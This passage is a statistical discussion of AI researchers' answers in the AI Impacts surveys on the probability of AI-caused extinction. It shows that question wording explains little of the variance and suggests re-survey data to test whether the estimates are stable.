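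The wording also explains very little of the disagreement between respondents. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, makes it possible to separate the effect of the wording from all other differences. The mean of all 2,637 answers to the three extinction questions in 2023 was 16.6%. The part of the variance that comes from differences between the wordings is:

(1,321 × 0.4² + 661 × 2.8² + 655 × 2.2²) / 2,637 = 3.2

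The total variance is about 560, so the wording accounts for roughly 0.6% of it. Two people who read the same question typically gave answers much further apart than the average answers to two different questions. The choice between these three wordings therefore explains little of why one researcher wrote 0% and another 50%.

That doesn't show that the researchers had settled opinions. The same person might write 2% on Monday and 20% on Friday, and in a single survey this instability would look like disagreement between people. All three wordings might also share a feature that raises or lowers every answer, such as the word "extinction", and comparing the wordings wouldn't reveal its effect.

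Each of the three accounts may be true of different people. A researcher who has followed the debate for years may distinguish between loss of control and misuse, while a colleague who has never considered the question may feel only that zero is too low and 50% too high. The colleague's answer would be sincere and would rule out some opinions, but whether it was 5% or 10% could depend on the wording. If many respondents are like this colleague, that would explain why the medians vary so little and why a narrower event can have a higher median than a broader event that includes it.

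AI Impacts may already have the data to show how common such respondents are. In 2022 it contacted everyone who had completed the 2016 ESPAI or the 2019 survey and repeated their old questions to compare the same people over time. An analyst could check whether those who gave "extremely bad" a high probability the first time did so again in 2022. If most of them kept roughly the same rank among respondents, they probably had a real opinion, even if the whole group had become more worried. If the ranks changed a lot, either many people had changed their minds in the years between or many of the original numbers were guesses. Asking again after a few weeks would help to tell these apart, because few people change their minds on such a question that quickly.
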